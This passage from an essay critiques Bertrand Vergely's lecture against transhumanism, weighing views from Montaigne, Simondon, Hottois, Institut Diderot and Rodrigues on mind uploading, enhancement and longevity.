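An unbeliever might try to save the argument by taking "what exceeds man" to mean nature, or the long history of life. The premise then becomes plausible, since no engineer could think up a human being from nothing. But it no longer excludes engineers, who work with the same nature and draw on far more knowledge than any one of them has. The Arcimboldo example has a similar problem, because the body does build every human face out of things like fruit and vegetables, by digesting them. Vergely would say that a living body does the building and that life comes from a creator, but whether life comes from a creator is the point in dispute.

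### Who believes it?

Vergely names no transhumanist who holds that self-programming and empathy would make a robot a man. The movement's own definition instead concerns people who already exist. In the wording Gallaher quotes, Humanity+, the main international transhumanist association, describes a movement for technologies that would "eliminate aging" and greatly enhance human capacities. Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), written from a critical standpoint, similarly describes the ultimate goal as getting rid of disease and perhaps death or, if eternity stays out of reach, uploading memory to the cloud.

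Uploading is closer to what Vergely attacks, because anyone who believes that a mind copied into a computer would still be the same person must think that a human being doesn't need a human body. But uploading tries to preserve an existing human life, whereas Vergely's robot starts from nothing.

French writers often use "posthumanism" for the hope or fear that something else will replace us. In *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme*, Ferry separates transhumanism from posthumanist "fantasies" before asking whether living to 150 is possible and desirable. Institut Diderot (2023) makes the same distinction in a booklet about the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier's work, saying that transhumanists want to go beyond man and posthumanists want to abolish him. The booklet favours neither and argues for a "humanisme de la finitude", a humanism that accepts limits. It cites Montaigne, who thought it impossible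 and monstrous for man to rise above humanity, like trying to make a handful bigger than the hand.

Vergely could also have cited Montaigne, a writer whom French unbelievers claim as their own, for a position very close to his own. In the lines that follow that comparison, Montaigne says that man will rise if God lends him a hand, by giving up his own means and letting heaven lift him.

Some transhumanists hold a view that resembles the one Vergely attacks. The 1998 Transhumanist Declaration extends moral concern to all sentient beings, including any future artificial minds. This is a claim about which beings we can wrong, and a being can matter morally without being human, as most people accept about dogs. To answer it, Vergely would have to argue that a machine cannot feel or that its feelings would not count, but his lecture addresses neither point.

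La Vie des idées (2025) recalls that Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, was already criticising the "mythical" image of the robot in the 1960s. His critique doesn't rely on theology. He thought people take the machine for a double of man and tacitly give it a soul and a separate existence. Simondon agrees with Vergely that the robot is not a man, but he would have criticised Vergely too. He thought the same culture despises machines as mere tools and fears them as rivals because it hasn't looked at how they work. Vergely considers whether the robot is human and concludes that it isn't, without asking what the machine does or who depends on it.

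His argument therefore puts no limit on what machines can do. A program that is not human may still diagnose an illness, write a sermon or put a translator out of work. The argument also doesn't address the fears that La Vie des idées itself treats as mythology. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other signatories of an open letter warned that nonhuman digital minds might threaten humanity's future. Proving that no machine can be human would not answer that warning.

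Vergely never uses the words "intelligence artificielle" in the lecture, and no other statement by him on AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found. He may have made one, since he has often written for Atlantico, which has a section on technology and AI.

### The case for enhancement

Near the end of the lecture, Vergely returns to transhumanism to discuss the augmented body. He says that transhumanists want a new man whose body would never die and could pass anywhere. He calls such a body "angélique", no longer human, and quotes Pascal's warning that whoever tries to play the angel plays the beast. This objection is strong against uploading, which would leave the body behind, but weak against a new heart valve or a drug that slows ageing, because people who want those are trying to keep their bodies.

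Gilbert Hottois, a Belgian philosopher who died in 2019, gave one of the most careful defences of enhancement in French. In *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme* ("Is transhumanism a humanism?"), he argues that improving human abilities is an old idea, but that medicine, robotics and biotechnology have now begun to put it into practice and may go on doing so indefinitely. He thought this deserved serious philosophy, and he broadly answered yes to the title's question. Humanists had always wanted to improve people, but mainly through education and culture. He saw no reason in principle to stop there now that science had shown the human body to be a product of ongoing evolution. Deprez introduces a later book by Hottois by reversing Vergely's worry and asking why man shouldn't be a cyborg by nature. People have always worn clothes and used tools, and nobody thinks that spectacles made them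 less human.

On this view, Vergely mistakes a series of small improvements for an attempt to become gods. A woman who lives to 150 in good health gains more time with her grandchildren, but she is still mortal. Many transhumanists prefer to speak of "amortality", meaning a very long healthy life in which an accident can still kill. Defenders of enhancement also suspect that people who praise limits are asking others to put up with pain. Vergely gives some grounds for this suspicion, since he called the suffering of waiting beneficial, but he has never asked anyone to refuse medicine.

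His question about a life without risk is a better objection to amortality than the charge of wanting to be God. If accidents became the only way to die, a careless step into the road might take several centuries from someone's life, and people with so much to lose could become timid. This argument is about how people behave and needs no theology, so a transhumanist has to answer it on transhumanist terms. It may be wrong, since young people have the most years to lose and are not generally cautious.

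Hottois's argument also has a gap. He can show that no clear line separates spectacles from the more ambitious projects, but a series of small steps can still lead somewhere bad. Institut Diderot raises a political difficulty that neither he nor Vergely settles, which is that the ideas come largely from powerful North American companies, and public deliberation tends to fade when such companies lead. Someone who accepted Hottois's philosophy might still object to Google deciding who gets to live to 150.

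Christians don't have to side with Vergely either. In *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme*, Rodrigues (2019) says that God created human beings as creators, who exercise power over the world and themselves freely and at some risk. He doesn't advocate transhumanism, and he asks where the limits of this power lie. But if God meant people to help shape themselves, doing so is not in itself an attempt to take God's place. A theologian has to judge each technique by what it does to the people who use it.

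Vergely might agree with more of this than his title suggests. He ends the lecture by granting that men and women today long for "une vie sans limite" (a life without limits), the desire his book attacks. He tells them they can have such a life by letting the fullness of God live in them.
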